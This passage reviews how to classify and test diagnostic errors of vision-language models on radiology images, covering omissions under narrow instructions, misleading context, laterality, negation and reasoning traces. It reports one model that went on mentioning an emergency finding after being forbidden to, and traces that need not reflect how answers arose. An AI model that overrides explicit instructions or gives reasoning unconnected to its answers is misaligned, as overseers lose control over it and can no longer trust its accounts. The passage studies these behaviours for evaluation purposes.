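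In the same driving study, the result depended heavily on how the image was removed. The small model SmolVLM kept its original decision 90% of the time when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but only 10% of the time when the researchers sent no image. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, the image-using VLMs never answered "yes" to a question about a finding when they received random noise or a photograph of a cat, and Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer. A model could therefore pass this test and still report an effusion on every radiograph. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on most kinds of question. Testers should keep the question's wording unchanged and use the same interface as the clinic, because models detected missing images more often through consumer chat interfaces than through programming interfaces.

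When the image is swapped, free-text answers need careful scoring, because a model that correctly describes the new film has not fabricated anything. Ahmed and colleagues used an automatic judge that was told what each replacement image showed, but people confirmed only about 60% of the mirages it reported. The figure was 48% for a judge given only the text. For a single disputed finding, a person can check whether each new report contains the same abnormality on the same side.

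## Satisfaction of search: what it is in people and how to test for it in a model

Kim and Mansfield's reviewers had only films and reports to judge whether satisfaction of search caused a miss. But a radiologist who reports a lung nodule and overlooks a broken rib might have overlooked the rib without the nodule there. To find out, researchers have to show radiologists the same broken rib with and without the nodule.

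### The same abnormality with and without a nodule

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) were the first to run this kind of experiment, in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*. They took chest radiographs with real abnormalities and made a copy of each with a simulated nodule added elsewhere in the image. Radiologists read both versions, and the researchers scored only the responses about the real abnormality, which was identical in the two. Accuracy was significantly lower when the nodule was present.

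In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied the same design outside medicine. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each scene came in three versions, with an easy-to-find face, a hard-to-find face or both. Sixty people without radiological training found 58.3% of the hard faces that appeared alone, but 48.1% of the same faces when the scene also contained an easy one. Among 18 radiologists at a conference, the rate fell from 68.5% to 50.0%. That sample is small, and each radiologist saw only six scenes with both faces.

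The radiologists' figures also suggest how often the label is wrong. They missed 31.5% of the hard faces when there was no easy face in the scene, and 50% when there was one. So about 63% of the misses in the two-face scenes (31.5 out of 50) would probably have happened without the easy face. A reviewer who called every missed second face "satisfaction of search" would be right only about 37% of the time. The share for real scans may differ, but a reviewer who sees only the film and the report can't estimate it.

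### Stopping early, or looking and dismissing

The name comes from a 1960s theory that a radiologist who finds one abnormality is satisfied and stops searching too soon. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991), Berbaum's group tested this by measuring reading times. Radiologists spent as long on films with two abnormalities as on films with one.

In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998) tracked the eye movements of 20 radiologists. When the radiologists missed an abnormality, they had looked at the area around it for 7.80 seconds if the film also contained a nodule and 7.45 seconds if it didn't. The nodule lowered the detection rate without shortening the time they spent looking.

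Psychologists later produced the same effect in students who searched for the letter T among L's. They renamed it "subsequent search misses" because the older name assumes a cause. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* describes two other explanations. One is that a first target primes people to look for similar things, and people do miss fewer second targets when the two are alike. The other is that the first target keeps occupying attention and working memory. In support of this, people missed fewer second targets when the first one vanished from the screen as soon as they found it.

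Newer evidence gives the early-stopping theory some support, so *How did I miss that?* and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* go too far in stating that Berbaum's group had shown it to be wrong. When the untrained participants in the forest experiment missed a hard face, they had searched for 16.5 seconds if it was alone, but only 12.8 seconds if they had already found an easy one. Those who gave up sooner after finding an easy face also tended to miss more hard ones, although the correlation was modest (−0.32).

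Hollingworth and colleagues point out that total reading time includes the time spent examining and reporting the first abnormality, which can hide a shorter search of everything else. This explanation fits a 2013 chest CT study, in which readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices. People probably stop too early in some cases and fail to recognise what they are looking at in others.

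### Inattentional blindness

Researchers put a picture of a gorilla the size of a matchbook into a chest CT and asked radiologists to search for lung nodules. Eighty-three percent of them did not report the gorilla, although many had looked straight at it. This is inattentional blindness, in which people fail to report something visible because their task directed their attention elsewhere. Ordinary clinical questions can have the same effect. When researchers asked 12 ophthalmologists to rule out melanoma, 11 missed signs of iron toxicity in the eye.

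Satisfaction of search has a different cause from inattentional blindness. The radiologists in Berbaum's experiments were looking for abnormalities of every kind, and a nodule made them worse at finding the others. In the CT experiment, the participants were not looking for a gorilla. The two labels therefore need different tests. The tester can check for satisfaction of search by adding or removing a first abnormality under the same instruction, and for inattentional blindness by changing the instruction for the same image.

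### A nodule work-up that leaves out the emergency

Kwan Soo Shin ran the second kind of test on AI models in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of scans, each pairing one of eight lung nodules with one of eight critical findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (air trapped under pressure around the lung) or free air under the diaphragm. Each model received every description with each of three instructions: to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, to report the nodule and nothing else, or to report all clinically significant findings. Two language models judged whether each answer included the critical finding, and the table gives the percentage that did.

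| Model | Detailed nodule work-up | Only the nodule | All significant findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 0 | about 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9 | 0 | about 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0 | about 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53 | 0 | about 100 |

The 8% figure for GPT-4o is probably too low, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer and would have missed a warning near the end of a long one. When Shin repeated the work-up requests three weeks later and had the judges read the full answers, the two OpenAI models included the critical finding in 19–20% of cases, still a large drop from 100%. Across all four models, 91% of these answers contained the nodule work-up that Shin had asked for, so the models were not simply failing at the task.

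Shin also gave 24 scenarios to three stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the critical finding in 83–96% of its answers to the two narrow instructions. In one answer, it called the emergency "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". It still reported 96% of the findings when Shin forbade mentioning them and warned that doing so would count as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported between 0% and 9%.

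GPT-5 omitted the critical finding from every usable answer to the narrow instructions. But many of its answers were empty because it had used its whole output allowance on reasoning, and only nine pairs of answers remained for the work-up request. Even though none of the nine answers to the narrow version reported the finding, the true reporting rate could be as high as 34% (the upper end of a 95% interval).

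In all these scenarios, the critical finding was written out in words, and the models had no image to read. The results therefore show how an instruction changes what a model reports, but they don't measure what it can detect in a scan.

### Stars and discs on chest images

Shin's image experiment is closer to the gorilla experiment. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto the lungs in 12 chest images and asked the four models in the table to count the rib pairs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned the star, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 50% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. When Shin asked the models to describe everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial", the rates rose to between 79% and 96%.

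The wording of that second request exaggerates the effect because it hints at what Shin had pasted in. GPT-4o also reported artificial objects in 4 of the 11 images that had none (36%). A plain request to describe the image would have made a fairer comparison. An audit found that two of the 12 images were duplicates and two others weren't radiographs, but the pattern remained when Shin excluded them.

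A pasted star is also easier to score than disease. Shin tried the rib-counting task on real radiographs without pasted objects. One model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but left it out when counting ribs. Shin could not calculate reliable rates, because the judges disagreed too often about real findings and the models refused too many requests.

### How much the model writes

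To find out what triggers the omissions, Shin returned to the text scenarios and varied the number of specific questions about the nodule. The models reported the critical finding every time when there were no such questions, but almost never when there was one. Haiku's reporting rate then rose from 0% with one question to 88% with three, while the OpenAI models stayed at 0%. Haiku's increase would not be expected if further questions simply used up more of the model's attention.

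Shin attributes this to output scope, meaning how broad an answer the model gives. Answers to a single question averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,046 for three questions and 1,770 for the open request. A very short answer about a nodule leaves little room for other findings. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI models still omitted the finding when more questions allowed longer answers. The number of questions and the length of the answer changed together, so separating their effects would require asking the same single question with different length limits.

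### A second model as a check

Shin then tested a remedy. GPT-4o-mini wrote nodule reports for 24 scenarios and omitted the critical finding from all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received each report with the original description and an open instruction to flag any critical finding the report had left out, and it flagged the missing finding in all 24 cases.

Shin also ran the checker on 24 scenarios without a critical finding, because a checker that always raised an alarm would have done equally well on the scenarios that had one. It raised three false alerts (12%), none of which reported a nonexistent emergency. One was an objection to the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and the other two were about missing statements that something was normal or stable.

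With only 24 scenarios of each kind, the 95% intervals are wide. The true catch rate could be as low as 86%, and the false-alert rate could be anywhere from 3% to 32%. Like the first model, the checker worked from a written description that already stated the critical finding, and this is the bigger limitation. A second model that has to find a small pneumothorax in the image may miss it as the first one did. The result supports using such a check against omissions caused by a narrow question, but it is no evidence that the check would catch findings the first model failed to see.

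### Whether the models merely obeyed

One could object that the models only did what Shin asked, but Shin replies that the same is true of people. In the original gorilla experiment, people watching a video of a ball game missed someone in a gorilla suit because the experimenter had told them to count passes. On this view, obedience and inattentional blindness are compatible explanations, because the instruction narrows attention.

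The reply is only partly convincing. Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice the gorilla, but a radiologist told to mention only nodules might notice it and leave it out. Shin's experiments measure only what the models report, so they can't distinguish these cases. Asking the model afterwards doesn't help, because it still has the image or description in its input and can process it again, whereas a person has to rely on what they noticed at the time. A tester with access to the model's activations could train linear probes to detect the finding under both the narrow instruction and the broader one. If the probes detect it equally well under both, the instruction probably affected only the report.

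For someone classifying errors, the wording of the request matters more. "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" doesn't forbid a warning about a tension pneumothorax, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed that a model can do the work-up and give the warning. Leaving out the warning is under-reading, and the coder can add that the omission depended on the instruction. If the prompt forbids mentioning anything except the nodule, the prompt's writer is at fault. The same applies when a prompt allows only one diagnosis, as in GPT-5's case of the two tarsal coalitions.

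Shin also calls the omissions a machine analogue of satisfaction of search, but the design doesn't support that. Every scenario contained a nodule, so the experiment can't show whether the nodule contributed to the omissions. The models might have left out the same critical findings if Shin had asked for a nodule work-up on a scan without a nodule.

### The matched-image test for a model

All the satisfaction-of-search experiments that Shin cites had human readers. Shin surveyed 116 earlier works, but looked for machine studies of inattentional blindness and of omissions caused by a task, so the survey doesn't establish whether anyone has run Berbaum's experiment on a VLM.

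Reporting one finding may well affect what a model reports next, though not necessarily in the way it does in people. If most training reports that mention a nodule describe no other abnormality, a model that has just written about a nodule becomes more likely to describe the rest of the image as normal, and may omit a second abnormality. Other pairs of findings could have the opposite effect. Rib fractures and pneumothoraces often occur together, so a sentence about a fracture may make the model more likely to report a pneumothorax, whether or not there is one.

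The human experiment needs few changes:

1. Collect films that show a test abnormality, such as a rib fracture, and similar films that don't. An expert should confirm both groups.
2. Make a second version of every film by adding a simulated nodule that doesn't overlap the test abnormality.
3. Submit each version in a new conversation with the same request to report all findings, and with no limit on the number of diagnoses.
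4. Score only whether the model reports the test abnormality.
5. Compare the detection rates and the false-positive rates with and without the nodule.

The model also has to report the nodule, or the experiment can't show what happens after a first finding. Most small models in Nishio's study rarely mentioned nodules, so the added nodule should be obvious. The tester should also make a control version with a harmless object of similar size, such as a skin electrode, because the model may react to the editing rather than the nodule.

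It is tempting to analyse only the reports that mention the nodule first, since the theory is about what happens after a first discovery. In human studies, this exaggerates the effect because it throws out the cases in which the second target was so easy that people found it first. Hollingworth and colleagues correct for this by calculating the detection rate to expect if the first target had no effect:

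$$\text{expected rate} = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the detection rate for the hard face on its own, and $q$ is the share of double detections in which the easy face came first. For the untrained participants, $p$ was 0.583 and $q$ was about 0.88, which gives an expected rate of about 55%. The actual rate was 46.2%. Comparing 46.2% directly with 58.3% would have overstated the loss by about 3 percentage points.

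The order of sentences in a model's report is even less informative, because many reports go through the anatomy in a fixed sequence. A model that always describes the lungs before the bones will mention the nodule before the fracture, regardless of how it processed them. The main analysis should therefore include every pair of films.

*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* notes that the presence of another target might cause misses even if the reader doesn't find it first, and that experiments on people have trouble separating this from the effect of finding it. With a model, testers can examine the two separately, because some software lets them write the opening of the model's report. They can take the film without the nodule, start the report with a sentence that describes one, and let the model continue. If the fracture disappears from the report, the words alone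 were enough to cause the miss. If it disappears only when the nodule is in the image, the cause lies in how the model processes the image.

The reasoning settings should also stay fixed, because a model that writes a long reasoning trace before its report might behave differently from one that doesn't. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues asked radiologists to describe their search aloud, and the effect shrank.

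### A real loss or more caution

If the nodule lowers the detection rate, the model may have become worse at telling films with a fracture from films without one. Or it may just need stronger evidence before it reports a fracture. The false-positive rate helps to separate these explanations, through a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{detection rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-positive rate})$$

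Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the model's evidence for a fracture follows one bell curve for films with a fracture and another of equal width for films without one, $d'$ is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. A model that can't tell the films apart has a $d'$ of zero.

Suppose that, on films without a nodule, two models both detect 70% of fractures and report a fracture in 10% of the films that have none. Their $d'$ is $0.52 + 1.28$, or about 1.81. When a nodule is present, both detect only 55% of fractures.

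| Condition | Detection rate (%) | False-positive rate (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, no nodule | 70 | 10 | 1.81 |
| Model A, with nodule | 55 | 10 | 1.41 |
| Model B, with nodule | 55 | 5 | 1.77 |

Model A has become worse at detecting fractures, since it finds fewer true ones while reporting just as many false ones. Model B has mostly raised its threshold for reporting a fracture. With its ability unchanged, a threshold high enough to halve its false positives would have lowered its detection rate to 56%, which accounts for about 14 of the 15 points it lost. Balanced accuracy would obscure this difference because it falls for both models, from 80% to 72.5% for model A and to 75% for model B.

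The two problems also need different fixes. A developer can restore model B to roughly its old detection rate, at its old false-positive rate, by making it report fractures more readily. Model A could return to a 70% detection rate only by also reporting fractures in about 19% of the films that have none.

Radiologists have shown both patterns. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the original experiment with 20 radiologists and 64 digital chest images. This time the nodule didn't affect accuracy or reading times, but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities. When the researchers reanalysed their older experiments, they found the same reluctance along with a loss of accuracy. They don't know why the effect has changed, but suggest that changes in training and practice may be responsible. So if a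 test finds that a model becomes more cautious but no less accurate, that still matches an effect seen in radiologists.

To detect a drop from 70% to 55% in how often the model reports the fracture, with 80% power, a tester needs about 85 pairs of films with a fracture if the nodule removes the fracture from 20% of the reports and adds it to 5%. If those figures are 30% and 15%, the tester needs about 155 pairs. Showing that $d'$ has fallen by 0.4 takes about 450 films with a fracture and 450 without, each in both versions, if the model's answers to the two versions are unrelated. The answers will usually be similar, which reduces the number. Where token probabilities are available, the tester can instead ask about the fracture directly and compare the AUC of the yes/no margin with and without the nodule. This measures discrimination independently of the model's threshold.

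### Labelling a single missed finding

A coder can run a small version of the same test on a single draft report that describes a nodule but omits a fracture. The coder removes the nodule with an image editor and has the model read the original and edited images 20 times each. If the fracture appears in 12 of the 20 reports on the edited image but only one of the 20 on the original, "satisfaction of search" is a reasonable label, provided that a similar edit elsewhere in the lung doesn't also make the model report the fracture. If the fracture is missing from nearly all 40 reports, the model would have missed it even without the nodule, and the error is ordinary under-reading.

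Most teams won't have time to edit every film. They should record the cases they don't test as "under-reading, another finding reported". This groups the cases for a later matched-image test without assuming that the first finding caused the miss.

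## Wrong diagnosis, wrong place and unclear report: the interpretive categories

Most of Kim and Mansfield's remaining categories describe errors that a radiologist makes after noticing a finding. The radiologist may link it to the wrong disease, trust a misleading history or an old report, or write something the referring doctor misunderstands. Each label depends on an assumption about what the radiologist saw, knew or meant. Testers can check some of these assumptions more directly in a model than in a person.

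### Faulty reasoning and lack of knowledge

A reviewer who labels an error as faulty reasoning or lack of knowledge assumes that the radiologist noticed the finding. Onder and colleagues attribute faulty reasoning mostly to cognitive biases, whereas lack of knowledge means that the radiologist couldn't interpret the finding even with adequate clinical information. Both errors can produce the same report, so the reviewer has to guess what the radiologist knew.

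With a model, the tester has less need to guess the cause of an error. Swapping the image shows whether the finding came from the scan or from the clinical notes. The tester can then describe the finding in a new conversation without the image and ask what it suggests. If the model can't name the disease from a good description, "lack of knowledge" fits. If it can, and it also detects the finding when asked directly, the error is faulty reasoning.

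Premature closure is one form of faulty reasoning. If it commonly caused models' errors, more reasoning ought to help, but it barely improved GPT-5's score on Radiology's Last Exam. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models of the time different reasoning budgets for images of unusual anatomy, and each model's accuracy varied by only 1 to 4 percentage points. This evidence is indirect, because a model could use the extra reasoning to defend its first idea.

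Releasing a case in stages, as in the example of the tumour under a nail, gives better evidence, but it needs a control in which the model gets the whole file at once. If the model is right with the whole file and wrong in stages, its early commitment probably caused the error. If it is wrong both times, there is no reason to blame premature closure.

### Labels from a distant branch of the disease tree

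Some wrong labels are much further from the truth than others. Schaper, Di Folco and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Aligning Abstraction in Vision-Language Models with Medical Taxonomies*, arranged chest X-ray findings in a tree with 117 nodes. They call an error a "catastrophic abstraction error" if the predicted and true labels share only the root. Calling a fracture a nodule is catastrophic because fractures are under the skeleton and nodules are under the lungs, but calling a fracture osteopenia (low bone density) is not.

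Each of the five models they tested compares an image with the text of every possible label and assigns the labels whose similarity exceeds a threshold, rather than writing a report. MedSigLIP was the most accurate, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 22%, but 19.5% of its results were catastrophic errors. The general-purpose model CLIP had an F1 score of only 12% and a catastrophic error rate of 0.5%.

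CLIP's low rate doesn't mean that it understands medicine better. Schaper and colleagues explain that a lower threshold makes a model more likely to assign at least one label from the correct branch. A model that assigned every label would never make a catastrophic error, so the rate means little without a count of over-calls. They first tried choosing thresholds that kept the rate at or below 1% on validation images. On the test images, this cut MedSigLIP's rate to 0.9% and its F1 score to 18%, but three of the five models still exceeded 1%. Fine-tuning CLIP on the tree worked better, giving an F1 score of 21% and a catastrophic error rate of 1.6%.

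A radiologist who checked the fracture example would record a missed fracture and a false nodule. Neither shows that the model reasoned from a finding to a disease, so errors of this kind should not be counted as faulty reasoning. Distance in the tree is more useful as a rough measure of severity, though it can mislead there too, because confusing a collapsed lung with pneumonia could be fatal even though both belong under "pulmonary and pleural diseases".

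### Location: the wrong area and the wrong place

Kim and Mansfield's location errors are findings that a radiologist misses because they lie outside the area being examined. A model's encoder processes the whole image, but a narrow question can similarly lead the model to miss findings elsewhere in the image.

Directing a radiologist to the right area should correct a location error. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with four models by cropping each image to the correct organ. On 589 questions about anatomy, the crop lowered every model's accuracy on closed questions, from 84.8% to 66.8% for GPT-5.5 and from 60.9% to 59.9% for GPT-5.1. Cropping also removes the surrounding anatomy, so pointing to the right area in the full image might still help.

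Models also report real structures in the wrong place. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) asked four models yes/no questions about whether one organ lay above, below, left or right of another in abdominal CT slices. They rotated and flipped the slices at random, so that textbook anatomy would not give the answer, and told the models to rely on the image. All four scored about 50%, which is chance.

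The researchers then rescored the left-right answers against normal anatomy. GPT-4o's answers matched the image 51% of the time and normal anatomy 76% of the time. Pixtral showed a weaker effect (51% and 57%), and the evidence for the other two models was slight or absent.

Markers made the influence of the organ names clearer. GPT-4o scored about 60% when each organ was marked with a letter and the question gave both names and letters, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?", but over 85% when the question mentioned only the letters. Pixtral, which did best with coloured dots, rose from 55% to 76%. The images and markers were the same in both conditions, so the organ names must account for the difference.

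Convention may explain part of the difference. Radiologists name sides from the patient's point of view, so the liver is to the right of the stomach in nearly every patient, however the picture is turned. The organ names may have prompted GPT-4o to answer that way. But this can't explain the results on the above-below questions. The models must have scored near 50% on those too, because their scores were about 50% both overall and on the left-right questions.

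Mayer and colleagues found a similar reliance on typical anatomy in newer models. They tested 25 models on 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matched images of typical anatomy. Average accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the unusual ones. GPT-5 fell from 80% to 44%, while three medical students fell only from 91% to 83%. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models counted two in 96% of cases. Telling the models that rare variants were possible raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for most of those tested, but a large gap remained.

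### Left and right

Wrong-side errors also occur in radiologists' reports. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* classifies them as errors of interpretation, in which the radiologist identifies the lesion but confuses the sides. Surgeons have removed a patient's only working kidney after such mistakes. People usually assume that the radiologist knows the convention and slipped.

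Some models seem to apply the wrong convention instead. Chen and colleagues asked models to draw a box around a structure on a named side, such as the left kidney, and counted how many boxes fell in the wrong half of the image. Each model had 56 usable answers.

| Model | Boxes on the wrong side | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 8 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 32 |
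| GLM-4V-Plus | 41 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 | 75 |

Guessing would produce about 28 errors. GPT-5.1 made 42, so it must have had some information about the side and reversed it. In a standard chest X-ray, the patient's right side appears on the left of the image, so a model that takes "left" to mean the left of the picture will consistently choose the wrong side. In *MedGround* (2026), a model checking descriptions of chest X-rays rejected valid ones for this reason. Reminding it of the convention raised the share it accepted from 89% to 97%.

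The tester should therefore state the convention in the prompt and run the case again. If the side is then correct, the error came from the convention, and keeping that sentence in the prompt fixes it. The tester can also mirror the image. A model that reads the side from the image should change its answer, while one that relies on typical anatomy will still place the heart on the left. GPT-5.5 earned its perfect score by drawing boxes, which doesn't guarantee that it will name the correct side in a draft report. Even for boxes, 0 errors in 56 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%.

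### Misleading histories and earlier reports

A reviewer who blames an error on satisfaction of report assumes that the radiologist would have read the image correctly without the earlier report. *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* describes a round structure, clearly visible on three successive films, that radiologists apparently dismissed each time. It treats the first error as a misjudgement and attributes the next two to the influence of earlier reports. This is plausible, but the later readers might have made the same misjudgement independently. We can't test this, because they can't reread the films as if they had never seen the earlier reports.

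That experiment is easy to run on a model. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) assembled 240 chest X-ray cases and asked ten models to choose one of 12 labels for each. They first showed the X-ray alone, then added either reliable or misleading context. A radiologist wrote the misleading texts by changing only the finding. Misleading earlier images came from other patients, and misleading arrows pointed away from the abnormality.

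The table covers only the cases that each model got right from the film alone, and its figures are averages across models. "Overturned" means the added context changed the right answer to a wrong one. The difference column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Added context | Overturned by misleading version (%) | Overturned by reliable version (%) | Difference (points) | Overturned answers that matched the misleading finding (%) |
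|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note on the current film | 78.1 | 13.3 | 64.8 | 85.3 |
| Earlier report | 60.9 | 28.1 | 32.8 | 64.7 |
| Reason for the examination | 45.6 | 31.3 | 14.3 | 64.2 |
| Earlier image | 35.7 | 29.2 | 6.5 | 18.0 |
| Arrow on the film | 61.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 16.5 |

Misleading text pulled the models towards a particular wrong answer, but images had a different effect. Adding a film from another patient overturned 35.7% of correct answers, and adding the patient's own earlier films overturned 29.2%, so most of the disruption came from adding a second image of any kind. Even an arrow pointing at the true abnormality overturned 42.4%, so pointing to the right area in the full image evidently doesn't help these models much.

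The reliable versions are an imperfect baseline, because a patient's earlier film can legitimately show a different condition and the reliable preliminary note contains the answer. The models also did poorly on the basic task, with accuracies of 8.3% to 35.8% from the film alone. Random guessing among 12 labels gives 8.3%, so some correct answers were luck, and almost any change to the prompt could overturn them.

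GPT-5.5 did better than guessing, with 73 correct answers, but in a later run a misleading earlier report overturned 55% of them and a misleading preliminary note overturned 77%. Telling the model that the image was the primary evidence made no clear difference, but telling it to prefer the image when the context disagreed cut the rates to 37% and 41%. Lee and colleagues didn't rerun the reliable texts with that instruction, so it may also have made the model ignore useful information.

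Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found an even stronger effect in a simpler task. Models classified 1,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal with the help of clinical text. GPT-5 scored 83% with matching text and 18% with text from a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. Replacing the image instead lowered its score only to 82%. Restrepo and colleagues report that misleading text overturned 31–66% of correct answers, depending on the model, but GPT-5's fall from 83% to 18% implies that at least 78% of its correct answers became wrong. The published rates may be shares of all cases, not just those the model first got right.

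Following the text is not necessarily bad reasoning. GPT-5 scored 83% from the text alone and 67% from the image alone. If the two sources err independently, the odds that the text is right when they disagree are

$$\frac{0.83/0.17}{0.67/0.33} \approx 2.4$$

A reader who had only these two verdicts should always side with the text and would score 83%, the same as GPT-5 scored with both the text and the image. The underlying problem is that the model gets little from the image. For a radiologist, seeing an obvious effusion is much stronger evidence than a note that omits it.

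The models did not simply follow any text they were given. When Restrepo and colleagues added up to five irrelevant reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%. MedGemma 1.5's accuracy fell further, from 85% to 71%.

Testers can therefore justify the label "satisfaction of report" for a model by removing the earlier report, or reversing what it states, and checking whether the error disappears. The published experiments don't quite reproduce the human error, because radiologists typically repeat an earlier omission, whereas the misleading texts in *MC-CXR* usually named a wrong finding. Using an earlier report that leaves out a visible abnormality would match the human error more closely.

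Kim and Mansfield's "prior examination" category also needs care when applied to models, because it assumes that the radiologist failed to consult an earlier scan. A model may receive the earlier scan and still be unable to compare it with the new one. In *TEMMED-BENCH*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models pairs of images from two visits and asked yes/no questions about what had changed. The best model, o4-mini, scored 79%, but most scored below 60%. When the models had to pick which of three image pairs matched a described change, the best score was 39%, while guessing would score 33%. Newer models may do better. A tester can check one by reversing the order of the two scans, which should change its answer from "worse" to "better".

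### Contradictions and lost negations

For a human reader, "poor communication" means that the radiologist read the image correctly but reported it unclearly, so a colleague can call and ask what the radiologist concluded. A model's report usually comes with no separate reading that anyone can consult. If someone asks the model what it meant, it generates a new answer, which may not reflect what led to the original report.

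The closest equivalent to a communication error is a report whose conclusion contradicts its findings, as when GPT-5 described over-inflated lungs on a chest film but called the film normal. The coder should check each statement against the image and mark the contradiction separately. To look for the cause, the tester can give the model its own findings as text, without the image, and ask for a conclusion. If the model again calls them normal, the fault lies in its interpretation. If it draws the right conclusion, the original one probably didn't follow from the findings, and "communication error" is at least a fair description.

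Losing the word "no" would also reverse a report's meaning. Zewe's *Study shows vision-language models can’t handle queries with negation words* describes MIT research on models that match images with captions. When the models had to choose among captions that stated what was or wasn't in an image, the best scored about 39%, and several did no better than chance. The researchers blame the training captions, which rarely mention what an image doesn't contain. Retraining on captions with negations raised accuracy on this task by about 30%.

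The result matters more for software that searches for similar cases than for models that write radiology reports, because report-writing models learn from very different text, in which phrases such as "no pleural effusion" are very common. For example, a search for patients with swollen tissue but no enlarged heart may return patients with both. To check a model that answers in text, the tester can ask "Is there an effusion?" and "Is it true that there is no effusion?" about the same film. If the model gives the same answer to both questions, it has a problem with negation, whatever the film shows.

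### What a reasoning trace is evidence of

Coders usually take labels such as anchoring from a model's reasoning trace. This is sound only if the trace reflects what produced the answer, and a trace can describe an image that doesn't exist. *CheXthought* reports that when several models were asked to interpret a chest X-ray step by step but were given no image, every model described abnormalities every time.

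Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether models' answers depend on their stated reasoning. They took explanations that LLaVA-Med and MedGemma had written for questions about scans and changed one detail in each, such as "enlarged" to "normal" or "left" to "right". They then replaced the model's reasoning with the edited text and let the model continue to the answer. On yes/no and similar questions, the answer changed to fit the edit in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the explanation without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers.

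So the text of a trace often influences the answer. But many edits come close to supplying the answer. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, and the edit changes "the heart is enlarged" to "the heart is normal", the model can answer by repeating the edited text. Answers followed edits about presence or absence in 86% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 74% for MedGemma. They followed edits that changed the side in only 17% and 47% of cases, although there were only 29 and 38 such edits. A trace that names the left lung is therefore weak evidence that the model based its answer on the left lung.

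LLaVA-Med also didn't use the requested format. It wrote about 11 words of justification, which the researchers had to separate from the answer. If the justification came after the answer, it can't have produced the answer. The experiment shows what happens when someone changes the text, but not why the model wrote the original text.

Bhowal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Moll and co-authors, who inserted cues, such as a made-up opinion attributed to a radiologist, into questions about chest X-rays. Cues in text changed the models' explanations more than cues in the image did, and the quality of an explanation was a poor predictor of whether the answer was right.

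### Anchoring, availability and other bias labels

There is a reasonable case for using bias labels as descriptions. "Anchoring" names a pattern that a checker can recognise, in which a model keeps its first diagnosis despite contrary findings. Datta and colleagues describe their bias labels as "observed tendencies rather than definitively established mechanisms". Traces also help people find statements to check. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a reader study in which full traces helped radiologists audit errors and finish reports sooner. The traces also made the radiologists more confident, which helps only when the trace is right.

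The labels are much weaker as explanations of what causes the errors. Datta and colleagues attributed GPT-5's preference for diagnoses such as pneumonia to availability bias and suggested, without access to its training data, that such cases were abundant there. They had also chosen difficult cases, many of them rare diseases, so a model that sensibly favoured common diagnoses would look biased on their test.

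A bias label can hide a simpler explanation. In a text-based case from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a model inferred HIV from a patient's use of co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir and settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, although a relapsed lymphoma was more likely. The evaluators called this anchoring, but they also noted that the model hadn't accounted for doctors routinely giving both drugs after chemotherapy or a transplant. The model may have lacked this information. Asking it when doctors prescribe the two drugs together would help to settle the matter. The answer affects the remedy, because a prompt to consider alternatives might help a model that anchors but can't supply missing knowledge.

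Experiments can give a bias label firmer support. *EchoBench* (2025) tests medical models with prompts built around named human biases, including deference to authority. Bhowal and colleagues object that the benchmark changes the content of the prompt along with its source. They kept a false statement's wording the same and changed only the person credited with it. MedGemma adopted the statement in 46.1% of cases when it was credited to "a senior radiologist" and 42.5% when it was credited to "a medical student". For LLaVA-Med, the figures were 24.2% and 24.0%. "Authority bias" describes a small, measured effect in one of the two models.

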